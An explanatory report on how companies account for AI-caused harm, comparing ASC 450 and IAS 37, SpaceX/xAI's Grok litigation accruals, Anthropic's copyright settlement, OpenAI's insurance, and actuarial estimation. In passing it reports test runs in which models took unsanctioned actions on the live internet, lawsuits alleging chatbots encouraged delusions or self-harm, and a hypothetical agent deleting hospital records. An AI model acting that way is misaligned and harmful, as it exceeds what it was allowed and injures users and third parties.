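ASC 450 gives no percentage for "probable", but accountants commonly read it as a chance of roughly 70% or more. When a company can estimate only a range of losses, as is often the case, it records its best estimate within the range, or the lowest figure if no other figure is a better estimate, and discloses how much more it might lose. A company that records the lowest figure and then loses in court will almost always pay more than it recorded.

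Companies leave most claims that nobody has made yet out of the notes to their financial statements. A company has to disclose such a claim only if someone will probably sue and there is a reasonable possibility that the company will lose. A developer therefore has nothing to disclose about fraud victims who never learn that the fraudster used its model.

### The international rule and its proposed revision

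Companies that use international standards follow IAS 37, which has a lower threshold because it defines "probable" as more likely than not. If every outcome in a range is equally likely, a company normally records the midpoint instead of the minimum.

Suppose some users sue a developer because its chatbot gave them dangerous medical advice. If they win, the court could award anything from $20 million to $100 million, with every figure equally likely, so the average award is $60 million. What the developer records depends on its chance of losing:

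| Chance of losing | Expected loss ($ million) | Recorded under ASC 450 ($ million) | Recorded under IAS 37 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 36 | 0, on the usual reading of "probable" | 60 |
| 80% | 48 | 20 | 60 |

Neither rule produces the expected loss in any of these cases. The American figure is always below it, and the international figure jumps from zero to above it once the chance of losing passes 50%. For a large number of similar claims, IAS 37 does require a probability-weighted figure. If 1,000 users have already suffered the same injury and each has a 30% chance of winning $50,000, the developer records 1,000 × 30% × $50,000 = $15 million. But IAS 37 also requires a past event, so a developer in London or Paris could not use this method for users its chatbot might injure next year.

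In November 2024 the IASB proposed changes to IAS 37. One would replace the current test for whether a company has an obligation. The new test would have three separate conditions, including that the obligation results from something the company has already done. The main effect would be that some companies record certain taxes and levies earlier. IAS 37 would still not cover future accidents.

Another proposed change matters more for harm that takes decades to appear. IAS 37 tells companies to discount payments that are far in the future but doesn't make clear whether the discount rate may reflect the risk that the company itself will fail to pay. A safe company might discount at 3% and a shaky one at 5%. For a payment of $100 million due in 20 years:

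- At 3%: $100 million ÷ 1.03²⁰ = $55 million
- At 5%: $100 million ÷ 1.05²⁰ = $38 million

A company that includes its own default risk in the discount rate reports a smaller liability for the same injuries if it is more likely to go bankrupt before paying. The IASB proposed that companies leave this risk out of the rate, which would stop them from reducing a provision because they may be unable to pay it.

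### The disclosure reform that FASB abandoned

Investors have long complained that American companies announce huge settlements with little warning. In June 2008 FASB proposed that companies disclose much more about lawsuits, including the likely outcome and the amount plaintiffs demanded or, if they named none, the company's own estimate of the most it could lose. Companies would also have disclosed remote claims if a loss could come within a year and would hurt them severely. A table would have shown how the accrual changed during the year, with separate lines for new claims, payments and revised estimates.

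FASB received more than 200 letters, and most opposed the plan. Lawyers argued that it would help plaintiffs. If a company faces a single lawsuit and reports a $30 million accrual for it, the plaintiff learns what the company expects to pay and has little reason to settle for $20 million. They also feared that explaining an estimate would force companies to give up the confidentiality of their lawyers' advice.

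In July 2010 FASB issued a milder proposal that no longer asked companies to predict the outcome and let them combine similar cases in the table. Companies would also have had to disclose insurance that might cover a claim, if the plaintiff could find out about it by other means. The lawyers still objected, and FASB dropped the project in July 2012. The SEC's staff had meanwhile been pressing companies to follow the existing rule more carefully.

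The lawyers' argument against disclosing reserves is good for a company with one large case but much weaker for a company with dozens, because a plaintiff cannot work out one case's share of a combined total. IAS 37 already requires companies to disclose the yearly movements in each class of provision. It addresses the lawyers' concern by allowing companies, in extremely rare cases, to withhold details that would seriously prejudice their position in a dispute.

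A forward-looking reserve would create another legal problem for an AI developer. Negligence cases often depend on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. A developer that recorded $50 million for injuries it expected from a new model would give future plaintiffs a document showing that it foresaw those injuries. Lawmakers who want honest estimates might therefore have to bar plaintiffs from using them as evidence.

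### SpaceX and the Grok lawsuits

In early 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, merged with xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and owns the social network X. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a prospectus for its June share sale, lists a litigation accrual of $530 million at the end of 2025 and $399 million at the end of March 2026. By its first quarterly filing as a listed company, in August, the accrual had fallen to $354 million, a third less than at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026).

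An accrual falls when a company pays a claim or decides that it will probably pay less. An investor would want to know which had happened, but SpaceX did not say why its accrual fell between December and March, and American rules did not require it to provide the table that would have shown the reason.

SpaceX does not report Grok's share of the total either. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, lists sexualized deepfake images from Grok alongside disputes over privacy, patents and content moderation. Much of the total may be unrelated to AI. A jury awarded a patent owner $105 million over Twitter's old video products, and the court added $67 million in interest. The European Commission fined X and related parties €120 million, or about $140 million, partly over its blue checkmarks. If SpaceX had accrued the patent award, the interest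 and the fine in full, they would have made up almost 60% of the accrual at the end of 2025. Both cases are under appeal, and SpaceX does not disclose how much it accrued for either.

The Grok cases began in January 2026. The plaintiffs, who include women, children's representatives and the city of Baltimore, among others, allege that Grok's image tools let people make sexualized pictures of others without consent. The plaintiffs in two proposed class actions allege strict liability and negligence, among other claims, and seek punitive damages. The alleged harm is close to the third-party harm that a forward-looking reserve would cover, since the people pictured need not have been Grok's customers.

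Under ASC 450, SpaceX could in principle have accrued at the end of 2025 for pictures that users had already made with Grok, even though nobody had sued yet, but not for pictures it expected them to make in January, however confident it was. Whatever SpaceX recorded for Grok, its total accrual fell by $131 million in the quarter when the first suits arrived.

For matters outside the accrual, SpaceX said it could not estimate the possible loss. Plaintiffs' demands are a poor substitute for such an estimate. A Dutch foundation that says it represents 11 million people wants between €250 and €2,500 for each of them over an advertising platform that Twitter used to own:

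- Lower demand: 11 million × €250 = €2.75 billion
- Higher demand: 11 million × €2,500 = €27.5 billion

Even the lower demand is several times SpaceX's entire accrual. In February 2026 an Amsterdam court refused to let the case proceed as a class action, so SpaceX may pay far less than these sums. FASB's 2008 proposal would have required companies to disclose such demands to investors, who could easily have mistaken them for forecasts.

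SpaceX's accrual of more than $350 million, which Swift describes as money "set aside," doesn't put any cash out of the company's reach. SpaceX does back other promises with guarantees. At the end of March 2026, it had $447 million of surety bonds for government licenses and self-insured workers' compensation programs. It also had $517 million of letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay, for customer contracts, insurance agreements and leases. At the end of 2025, restricted cash backed all of its letters of credit, which then totaled $348 million. These guarantees protect governments, employees and business partners, who have the bargaining power to demand security in advance, unlike people whose faces appear in Grok images.

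SpaceX also warns investors about cyberattacks and faults in AI agents, and says it relies on its own funds to cover losses from breaches and failures of its computer systems. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists $51.3 billion of cash at the end of September 2026, up from $24.7 billion at the start of the year. That is about 145 times the accrual the company reported in August.

### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement

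The best-documented large payment by an AI developer is Anthropic's settlement over how it obtained books, not over anything its models did after release. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books. Authors sued in 2024, and in June 2025 a judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025) reported on 5 September that the company would pay at least $1.5 billion plus interest. The trial had been due three months later.

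The case illustrates how little the lowest figure in a range can tell investors. US copyright law generally lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 per work, with the top figure for willful infringement. The settlement covers about 480,000 books:

- Minimum award: 480,000 × $750 = $360 million
- Maximum award: 480,000 × $150,000 = $72 billion
- Settlement: $1.5 billion ÷ 480,000 = about $3,100 a book

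If Anthropic had thought a loss probable before the settlement but had no best estimate, it would have recorded $360 million, less than a quarter of what it agreed to pay. It would have recorded nothing if it had thought a loss only reasonably possible.

Once the parties had agreed on a settlement amount, the loss was both probable and easy to estimate, so ASC 450 required Anthropic to record the whole charge no later than the quarter that ended in September 2025, although it would pay most of the money later. The agreement split the payment into four parts, with interest on the last two. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, citing a report by the authors' lawyers, gives the date of the first $450 million payment and the deadline for the second.

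| Date | Event | Payment ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | Anthropic downloads the books | |
| September 2025 | Anthropic and the authors settle | |
| Shortly after preliminary approval in September 2025 | First payment due | 300 |
| Shortly after final approval in July 2026 | Second payment due | 300 |
| 19 August 2026 | Anthropic makes the third payment | 450 |
| 25 September 2027 at the latest | Fourth payment due | 450 |

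The charge came three to four years after the copying. An expected-loss rule could have brought it forward only if Anthropic had expected to lose, and the law on AI training was still unsettled when it downloaded the books. In this respect, the company resembled a bank in 2006 that did not expect house prices to fall.

The settlement did not end the litigation. Music publishers have brought two copyright suits against Anthropic, the first over about 500 works, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. The publishers believe the second will be among the largest non-class-action copyright cases in the United States. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus lists copyright liability among nearly 100 pages of risk factors, according to ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld's *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (2026). A risk factor warns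 investors of a possible loss, but it does not reduce profit or create a liability in the accounts.

Anthropic can afford settlements of this size. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand, so the $1.5 billion settlement is little more than 1% of its money. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX both had more than twice the $20 billion that Trout used to test developers' finances, so the judgment-proof problem now begins at much larger losses for them.

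But both companies plan to spend that money, so it isn't a reserve. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. SpaceX owed lenders $29.1 billion at the end of March. A developer may have spent its cash by the time a court awards damages for a model released today.

Anthropic's accounts also include a far larger charge that involved no cash. The company reported a loss of about $80 billion, which Mowshowitz attributes to notes it had issued to investors. When Anthropic's shares rose in value, it had to revalue the notes and record the increase as a loss. Accountants therefore do record very large liabilities whose eventual cost is uncertain. The notes qualify because Anthropic had already signed contracts with the noteholders, whereas it has no contracts with future accident victims.

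Anthropic's directors may have more freedom than most to protect future victims voluntarily. The company's *Form S-1* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. A board with that duty could defend putting cash in a trust for future victims, though the duty doesn't require one.

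### OpenAI's insurance and the new exclusions

OpenAI has bought far less insurance than it might need. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the company had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of Anthropic's settlement, though it is in line with Trout's estimate for catastrophe cover. An executive at Aon, the broker that helped OpenAI, told the newspaper that insurers did not yet have enough capacity for model developers.

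According to the same report, OpenAI had discussed setting aside money from its investors to pay claims, and had considered creating a captive insurer. Either would be closer to a funded reserve than anything SpaceX has disclosed for AI harm. The accounting for a captive would be almost the reverse of an ordinary accrual, which lowers reported profit without setting cash aside. If OpenAI paid its captive a $500 million premium, the captive would have that money to pay claims, and its regulator could limit how much OpenAI took back. But the premium would cancel out in the group's combined accounts, because one part of the group had paid another. OpenAI's reported profit would not change until the group had an actual loss to record.

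ASC 450 does not prohibit such savings. It lets a company label part of its retained profits as "appropriated" for possible losses if the amount stays within shareholders' equity and the company still charges actual losses against profit. The label alone does not protect victims, but a developer can protect them by setting up a trust or captive insurer without waiting for FASB to change the rule.

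If OpenAI pays plaintiffs with investors' money, those investors may bear the loss. They gave OpenAI the money to build better models and data centers, and some might have paid less for their shares if they had known that part of it would go to plaintiffs. A lower share price would be useful because it would reflect some of the expected liability.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from the ordinary policies of businesses that use it. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for AI-related injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a general liability policy. A narrower version leaves physical injuries covered. State regulators, who review policy wording, have approved AI exclusions.

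Suppose a restaurant's chatbot tells a customer with a nut allergy that a dish is safe, and the customer ends up in hospital. If its insurance policy contains the broad exclusion, the restaurant may have to pay from its own money. If it can't, the customer has more reason to sue the developer. The exclusions could therefore increase developers' liability even if chatbots made no more mistakes. They may also encourage businesses to demand indemnities, or promises to cover such losses, from developers. Companies already give these to some customers. SpaceX had accrued nothing for its indemnities at the end of 2025, because it did not consider a payment probable or could not estimate one.

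Nobody yet knows the cost of the largest group of claims against OpenAI over what its chatbot told people. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted suicide or violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It points to the protections it has built for younger users. ASC 450 lets OpenAI record no liability for these cases if its lawyers cannot yet say whether it will lose or how much a court might award, even if it privately expects some of them to be expensive.

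## Whether the expected harm from AI can be estimated

A forward-looking reserve would require a harder estimate than a lawsuit does, because it would also cover accidents that have not happened yet. The difficulty depends on the kind of harm. A customer-service chatbot that sometimes quotes the wrong refund policy will repeat the mistake many times, and someone can count the complaints. In mass litigation, such as the suits over what ChatGPT told its users, a few court rulings may decide thousands of claims. A catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a power grid, may never happen, so there is no record to calculate an average from.

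### Frequent small claims

For small claims, a developer can multiply three numbers. Suppose its agents carry out 200 million tasks a year, one task in a million leads to a claim, and the average payment is $5,000:

200 million × 1/1,000,000 × $5,000 = $1 million

The developer knows how many tasks its agents carry out, and it would learn the other two numbers from a year or two of claims. Contracts also limit some payments. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap its liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous twelve months. The cap does not apply to third parties whom the system injures.

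Outsiders have much less information. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London insurance market found that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data". Insurers may not recognize the AI losses they pay. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes reports an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in ordinary policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude it.

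Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, tried to manage without claims data. They price each task from the log of what the agent did:

1. Software sorts every action in the log into a class, such as reading, writing or deleting.
2. It scores each action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes, and how easily someone could trace a loss to it. An action that changes nothing, such as reading a file, scores zero.
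3. It combines the scores with the customer's assets and the terms of the insurance to get an expected claim.

Suppose the scores imply a 0.5% chance of a $200,000 loss, the customer pays the first $10,000, and the method reduces the remaining claim by a fifth because the cause is uncertain. The expected claim is 0.5% × 0.8 × $190,000 = $760.

In a simulation of 25,000 tasks, a flat price for all users of the same product differed from the loss by an average of $17,700 a task, while prices based on the logs differed by $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a task, and financial companies underpaid by up to $55,000. Xu and colleagues also used 1,000 real logs from coding agents to test when to stop an agent or have someone review its work. Intervening only when it would save more than it cost reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%.

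These results are weaker than they look because nobody has a history of settled claims for AI agents. Xu and colleagues instead generated the losses with their own rules. The log-based prices draw on the same information as those rules, so the simulation shows that logs would be very useful if the rules were right. An expert reviewer accepted 295 of 300 labels that the rules produced, but Xu and colleagues concede that this does not confirm the size of the losses. They also restrict the method to agents with a defined job and limited permissions, because a general-purpose agent does too many different things for its past tasks to be a reliable guide.

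Even good claims data would quickly become outdated. If a developer releases a model every four months and claims take a year to arrive, it has released three newer models by the time it learns how the first one failed. The old claims still help it estimate what it owes for the old model, much as an insurer estimates claims that have been incurred but not reported, but they are a poorer guide to the newest model. A model that makes half as many mistakes per task will still make five times as many in total if customers give it ten times as many tasks. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that agents' capabilities appear to be growing faster than their reliability, and that incidents are becoming more severe as a result.

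### When one model serves many customers

Small claims stop being predictable when one flaw causes many of them, as in Nagaraj and Lee's example of 1,000 businesses that depend on one model. Xu and colleagues give a formula for this. If a shared failure has a probability *q* in any year and raises the average loss per customer by *D*, then, as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss approaches:

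*q*(1 − *q*)*D*²

The formula does not include the number of customers, so adding customers cannot reduce the variance below this level. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year, which is an expected loss of $1,000. The table gives the standard deviation of the average loss, which measures how far that average typically is from $1,000.

| Number of customers | If losses are independent | If one failure hits everyone |
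|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,950 | $9,950 |
| 100 | $995 | $9,950 |
| 10,000 | about $100 | $9,950 |

With 10,000 customers, the developer reserves $10 million whether their losses are independent or occur together. If the losses are independent, the total will rarely differ from the reserve by more than about $2 million, but a failure that affects every customer would cost the developer $1 billion.

Real claims will include both isolated and widespread losses. A chatbot that misreads one customer's unusual question causes a loss for that customer alone, but a faulty update can affect every customer on the same day. CSIS compares the risk of widespread loss to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a fault in one company's security software stopped computers around the world. A developer could reduce this risk by releasing each update to a few customers first, though this would not catch a flaw that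 stays hidden for months.

### The nine Berliner criteria

Insurers' standard test for new risks is a set of nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to businesses' risks from generative AI.

| Criterion | What an insurer wants | What the Geneva Association found |
|---|---|---|
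| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Hard to judge unless someone checks outputs systematically |
| Maximum loss | The insurer can bear the worst case | Fails: one fault could cause massive disruption |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Fails: fines and misinformation could be very costly |
| Frequency | Losses are common enough to measure | Too little data now, probably enough in the medium term |
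| Information | The customer knows little that the insurer does not | Fails: insurers struggle to verify safeguards |
| Premiums | Prices cover the losses and customers can afford them | Uncertainty raises prices, which hurts small firms |
| Coverage limits | Customers find the limits high enough | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
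| Law | The law permits the cover | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing |

CSIS reports these results inconsistently. In its summary, generative AI fails three criteria and is under strain on five more, but in its list of key judgments, it fails three and is at risk on the other six. The key judgments also list loss frequency as a failure instead of average loss. The summary appears to be correct, since it agrees with CSIS's detailed discussion. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) also single out maximum loss, average loss and information in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, the Geneva Association's short version of its research.

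The Geneva Association calls its ratings inherently subjective, and a risk that fails them can still be suitable for a reserve. An insurer needs to know the largest possible loss because it has promised to pay, while a reserve covers only the expected loss. A developer also knows far more about its models than an insurer does, but the developer's auditor would face much the same problem as the insurer and would have to rely on the developer's tests. Failing the rating for average loss is the most serious problem for a reserve, because a company cannot calculate an expected loss without an average.

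### Mass litigation

Testudo, which sells AI insurance, counted more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025, according to Gallagher Re, the reinsurance broker that published the data. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) puts the growth at 978% from 2021 to 2025, which implies a starting count of only about 65. Intelligent Insurer's *US GenAI lawsuits surge nearly 1000% from 2012 to 2025* (2026) gives the same percentage but a different starting year, and reports that growth accelerated from 59% in 2023–24 to 137% in 2024–25.

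The number of AI lawsuits depends heavily on what qualifies as one. CSIS also cites a Wolfe Research estimate that consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits against American businesses in 2025, more than Testudo's approximate total for six years. Neither number measures what defendants will pay. The most common claims in Testudo's data were for patent and copyright infringement, according to Insurance Insider US's *AI litigation up 137% in 2025*, so the trend is weak evidence about injuries.

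CSIS argues that AI losses have no stable average because they range from 812 Canadian dollars over an Air Canada chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. It attributes both to AI systems that confidently produce false content. But Anthropic paid for pirating books, and another of CSIS's examples, the engineering firm Arup, lost $25 million after someone used a deepfake of its executives. Developers would get more stable averages by sorting claims by type, but each type would have fewer cases.

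Court rulings also make the outcomes of claims depend on each other, even if the accidents were independent. In the earlier example of a provision under IAS 37, 1,000 injured users each had a 30% chance of winning $50,000, so the developer recorded $15 million. If each case depends on its own facts, about 300 users will win and the developer will pay close to that amount. But if every case depends on whether the law treats a chatbot as a product, the developer will pay either $50 million or nothing.

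Legal data probably go out of date more slowly than data on a model's mistakes, since a ruling about one chatbot may also apply to its successors. Once courts have decided some cases and companies have settled others, a developer can use the awards and settlements to estimate what similar claims will cost. Until then, it has to guess how judges will rule on a question they have not yet considered.

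### Models of AI-enabled attacks

For harm with no claims record, researchers have tried to build estimates from the steps of an attack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The team estimated these figures for attackers without AI, and then for attackers with an AI that could solve particular test problems. Nine security experts provided the AI estimates for one kind of attack, and language models simulating experts provided estimates on a larger scale. The team then drew random values from the estimates many times to get a range of total damage.

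The AI systems of the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the test problems got harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. The inputs can also change quickly. According to a Gallagher Re analysis cited by CSIS, the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026.

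Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar calculation to estimate how much harm AI adds. Suppose criminals make 1 million attacks a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $50,000. With AI, they make 1.2 million attacks and 1.5% succeed:

- Without AI: 1,000,000 × 1% × $50,000 = $500 million
- With AI: 1,200,000 × 1.5% × $50,000 = $900 million
- Added by AI: $400 million

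Anterola and colleagues then adjust the added harm for how the developer releases the model. Restricting access lowers the figure, and publishing the weights can raise it.

Small errors compound in models that multiply the chances of success at each stage of an attack. If an attack has five stages, each with an estimated 80% chance of success, its estimated chance of succeeding overall is 33%. If the true chance at each stage is 90%, the overall chance is 59%, and the expected harm is 80% higher than estimated.

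The baseline cost of cybercrime is also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues assume that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. (The FBI received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024.) Because of the width of the 90% range alone, a 1% increase from AI could add anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion in harm. They chose most of their other inputs themselves to illustrate the method, and they found too little evidence to support any numerical estimate for biological weapons.

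A developer would also need to estimate how much of the added harm a court would make it pay for.

### Why rare catastrophes defeat averages

The absence of an AI catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT's release is weak evidence that one is unlikely. If the chance were 20% every year, four years would still pass without one 41% of the time. The models of 2022 could also do much less than those of 2026, so the early years are a poor guide to the danger now.

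Safety tests provide some evidence before any harm occurs. CSIS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found models from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Nobody knows how to convert that rate of misbehaviour under test conditions into a probability of a billion-dollar loss.

The size of the losses is as hard to estimate as their frequency. Actuaries often describe losses that are mostly small but occasionally enormous with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)ᵃ. Here *m* is the smallest loss, and a lower *a* makes huge losses more common. When *a* is above 1, the average loss is:

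*m* × *a*/(*a* − 1)

When *a* is 1 or less, the average is infinite. The average of the recorded losses then never settles, because sooner or later a new loss is large enough to outweigh the earlier ones. The table assumes a smallest loss of $1 million. The last column gives the average payment by a developer that can pay at most $20 billion for any one loss.

| *a* | Median loss ($ million) | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion | Average loss ($ million) | Average payment, up to $20 billion ($ million) |
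|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.7 | 1 in 7,900 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 1 in 2,000 | 11 | 7.3 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 in 1,000 | Infinite | 10.9 |

The median losses are almost the same, so a developer could hardly tell from its ordinary accidents which row it was in. At *a* = 1.1, half of the expected loss comes from losses above $1 billion. A developer with 100 recorded losses would have a 95% chance of never having seen one that large, and the average of its recorded losses would then probably be less than half of the true average. It also could not estimate *a* accurately from those 100 losses. If the true value were 1.2, its estimate would usually fall between about 1.0 and 1.4, which puts the average loss anywhere from 3.5 times the smallest loss to infinity.

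Nobody has shown that AI losses follow this distribution, but other distributions with very large, rare losses cause similar trouble.

The last column varies much less than the one before it, because a company's assets limit what it can pay. A developer can therefore estimate its liability more easily than the harm it causes, but only because victims bear all losses above that limit. This estimate covers only the size of a typical payment, and the developer still needs to know how often it will have to pay.

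### Whether a rough estimate is better than none

A developer that records nothing for future harm is in effect estimating it at zero, which is almost certainly too low. Trout argues that even crude approximations of catastrophic costs could improve developers' decisions, because competition and optimism now lead them to downplay these costs. The Geneva Association urges insurers to start with scenarios and trial products instead of waiting for perfect data. For new risks at banks, the European Central Bank preferred a reasoned overlay to no provision at all.

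The objection is that a number in audited accounts looks more reliable than a guess. Investors who see a reserve of $5 million may conclude that the danger is small, even though the developer had no good way to tell whether the expected harm was $5 million or $500 million. Managers could also smooth profits by moving the reserve up or down within that range.

A rough estimate of the expected loss is more accurate than recording zero, provided the estimate is above zero and less than twice the true figure. If the true expected loss is $50 million, for example, recording zero is wrong by $50 million, while any estimate between zero and $100 million is wrong by less.

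Small claims will usually pass this test. A developer might badly overestimate them in the first year, but it can correct its estimate as claims arrive, and an auditor can compare the estimate with the actual claims. For small claims, Trout's argument for rough estimates is stronger than the objection.

In mass litigation, the objection applies mainly to reporting a single figure. A developer that will owe either $50 million or nothing misleads investors if it reports only an expected loss of $15 million, but not if it also reports both outcomes and explains which legal question determines which one occurs. The single figure also becomes more useful after the first settlements.

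An estimate of the expected harm from catastrophes could easily be ten times too high or too low, and there are no regular claims to check it against. Insurers' prices do not solve this problem, because they may be far above the losses insurers expect. Trout expects catastrophe cover to cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. A 6% premium would match the losses if the insurer paid the full limit about once every 17 years, but insurers add a large margin when they cannot judge a risk.

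The objection therefore holds against a catastrophe reserve that is presented as a measure of expected loss. It is weaker against Trout's own argument, which is about incentives. A compulsory premium that grows with deployment can still slow a developer down, even if nobody can say whether it is half or twice what it should be. But if regulators set it ten times too high, it could stop deployments whose benefits outweigh their risks.

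## An AI reserve worked through with numbers

Suppose a developer with $100 billion of assets and no debts has to reserve for the harm its models will cause over the next year. The company is imaginary, and every figure for it is an invention. It expects three kinds of claim:

- Small claims: 40,000 people each claim $10,000, and each claim has a 25% chance of success. The expected cost is 40,000 × $10,000 × 25% = $100 million.
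- Mass litigation: there is a 10% chance of lawsuits that cost $3 billion in total. The expected cost is 10% × $3 billion = $300 million.
- Catastrophe: there is a 0.1% chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is 0.1% × $500 billion = $500 million. But the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is 0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million.

The reserve is therefore $500 million, while the expected harm is $900 million. The $400 million difference is catastrophe damage that the developer could not pay for.

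This comparison favors the reserve because it assumes that people whose claims fail were not harmed. Suppose instead that the models hurt all 40,000 small claimants, and that the lawsuits concern $3 billion of injuries that will happen whether or not the courts blame the developer. Expected harm is then $400 million + $3 billion + $500 million = $3.9 billion, while the reserve is still $500 million.

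### Changing the chance of a catastrophe

Nobody has claims data that could show whether the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, a tenth of that or ten times as much. The choice changes both totals:

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected harm ($ million) | Reserve ($ million) | Harm the reserve leaves out ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 450 | 410 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 500 | 400 |
| 1% | 5,400 | 1,400 | 4,000 |

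Expected harm is twelve times as high in the last row as in the first, but the reserve is only a little more than three times as high. An investor who saw only the reserve would underestimate how much more dangerous the last developer is than the first.

The reserve also depends on the developer's wealth. If its assets fell to $50 billion, its expected liability for a catastrophe would halve and its reserve would drop to $450 million, even though its models would be just as dangerous. A rule could prevent this by requiring developers to ignore the limit of their own assets, much as the IASB wants companies to ignore their own default risk when they discount a provision. The reserve would then be $900 million, which would be a better measure of danger but no longer an estimate of what the developer will pay.

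### One incident and a $600 million charge

Now suppose one of the developer's agents deletes patient records at several hospitals, and lawyers start to sign up patients. No court has ruled on anything, but the developer raises its estimate of the chance of mass litigation from 10% to 30%:

30% × $3 billion = $900 million

The developer has to charge another $600 million against profit at once, and its reserve rises from $500 million to $1.1 billion.

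Its competitors may have to do the same. If they sell similar agents to similar customers, the incident is evidence about their products too. Five such developers would together record $3 billion in charges in one quarter, and investors would probably become nervous at the same time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the industry's reputation as a kind of shared liability, because an AI accident like Three Mile Island would hurt every leading developer, including uninvolved ones.

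The careless developer's own reserve includes none of the $2.4 billion that its four competitors have to charge, so it has too little reason to prevent the incident. Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar result for cyberattacks that spread between firms. Each firm spends too little on prevention, and the more damage it can pass on to others, the larger the shortfall.

The charge is a minor problem for this developer, since $600 million is 0.6% of its assets and no regulator requires it to maintain a capital ratio. A bank in the earlier example had to cut its lending by 8% after a proportionally similar charge, because it had to keep its capital at 9% of its loans. If the rule required a start-up with $2 billion in cash to fund the same increase, the start-up would have to set aside 30% of that cash when it was hardest to raise more.

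The harm from a cutback also depends on what the company cuts. A bank that stops lending after a shock hurts firms that did nothing to cause it. A developer that withdraws its agents from hospitals until it understands the fault loses revenue but exposes fewer people to the fault, so a safety regulator would want some of this "procyclical" effect. But it would be bad if the developer kept selling the agents and cut its testing staff, who bring in no revenue.

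### Averages and buffers

The developer could soften the jump by averaging its last five years' estimates. Suppose it put the chance of mass litigation at 10% in each of the four years before the incident and at 30% from the year of the incident onward. The average in the year of the incident is (4 × 10% + 30%) ÷ 5 = 14%.

| Year | Reserve on the current estimate ($ million) | Reserve on the five-year average ($ million) |
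|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 500 | 500 |
| Year of the incident | 1,100 | 620 |
| One year later | 1,100 | 740 |
| Two years later | 1,100 | 860 |
| Three years later | 1,100 | 980 |
| Four years later | 1,100 | 1,100 |

The average replaces one charge of $600 million with five of $120 million. But in the year of the incident, the accounts show investors a 14% chance of mass litigation when the managers believe it is 30%. This repeats the main fault of the incurred-loss rule, which delayed bad news. Averages also suit AI badly because they give a model the developer retired three years ago as much weight as its newest one.

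A buffer built in good years works better. If the developer sets aside an additional $150 million a year, it has $600 million after four years and can cover the whole increase without raising new money. If the incident comes after two years, the developer has $300 million, half of what it needs.

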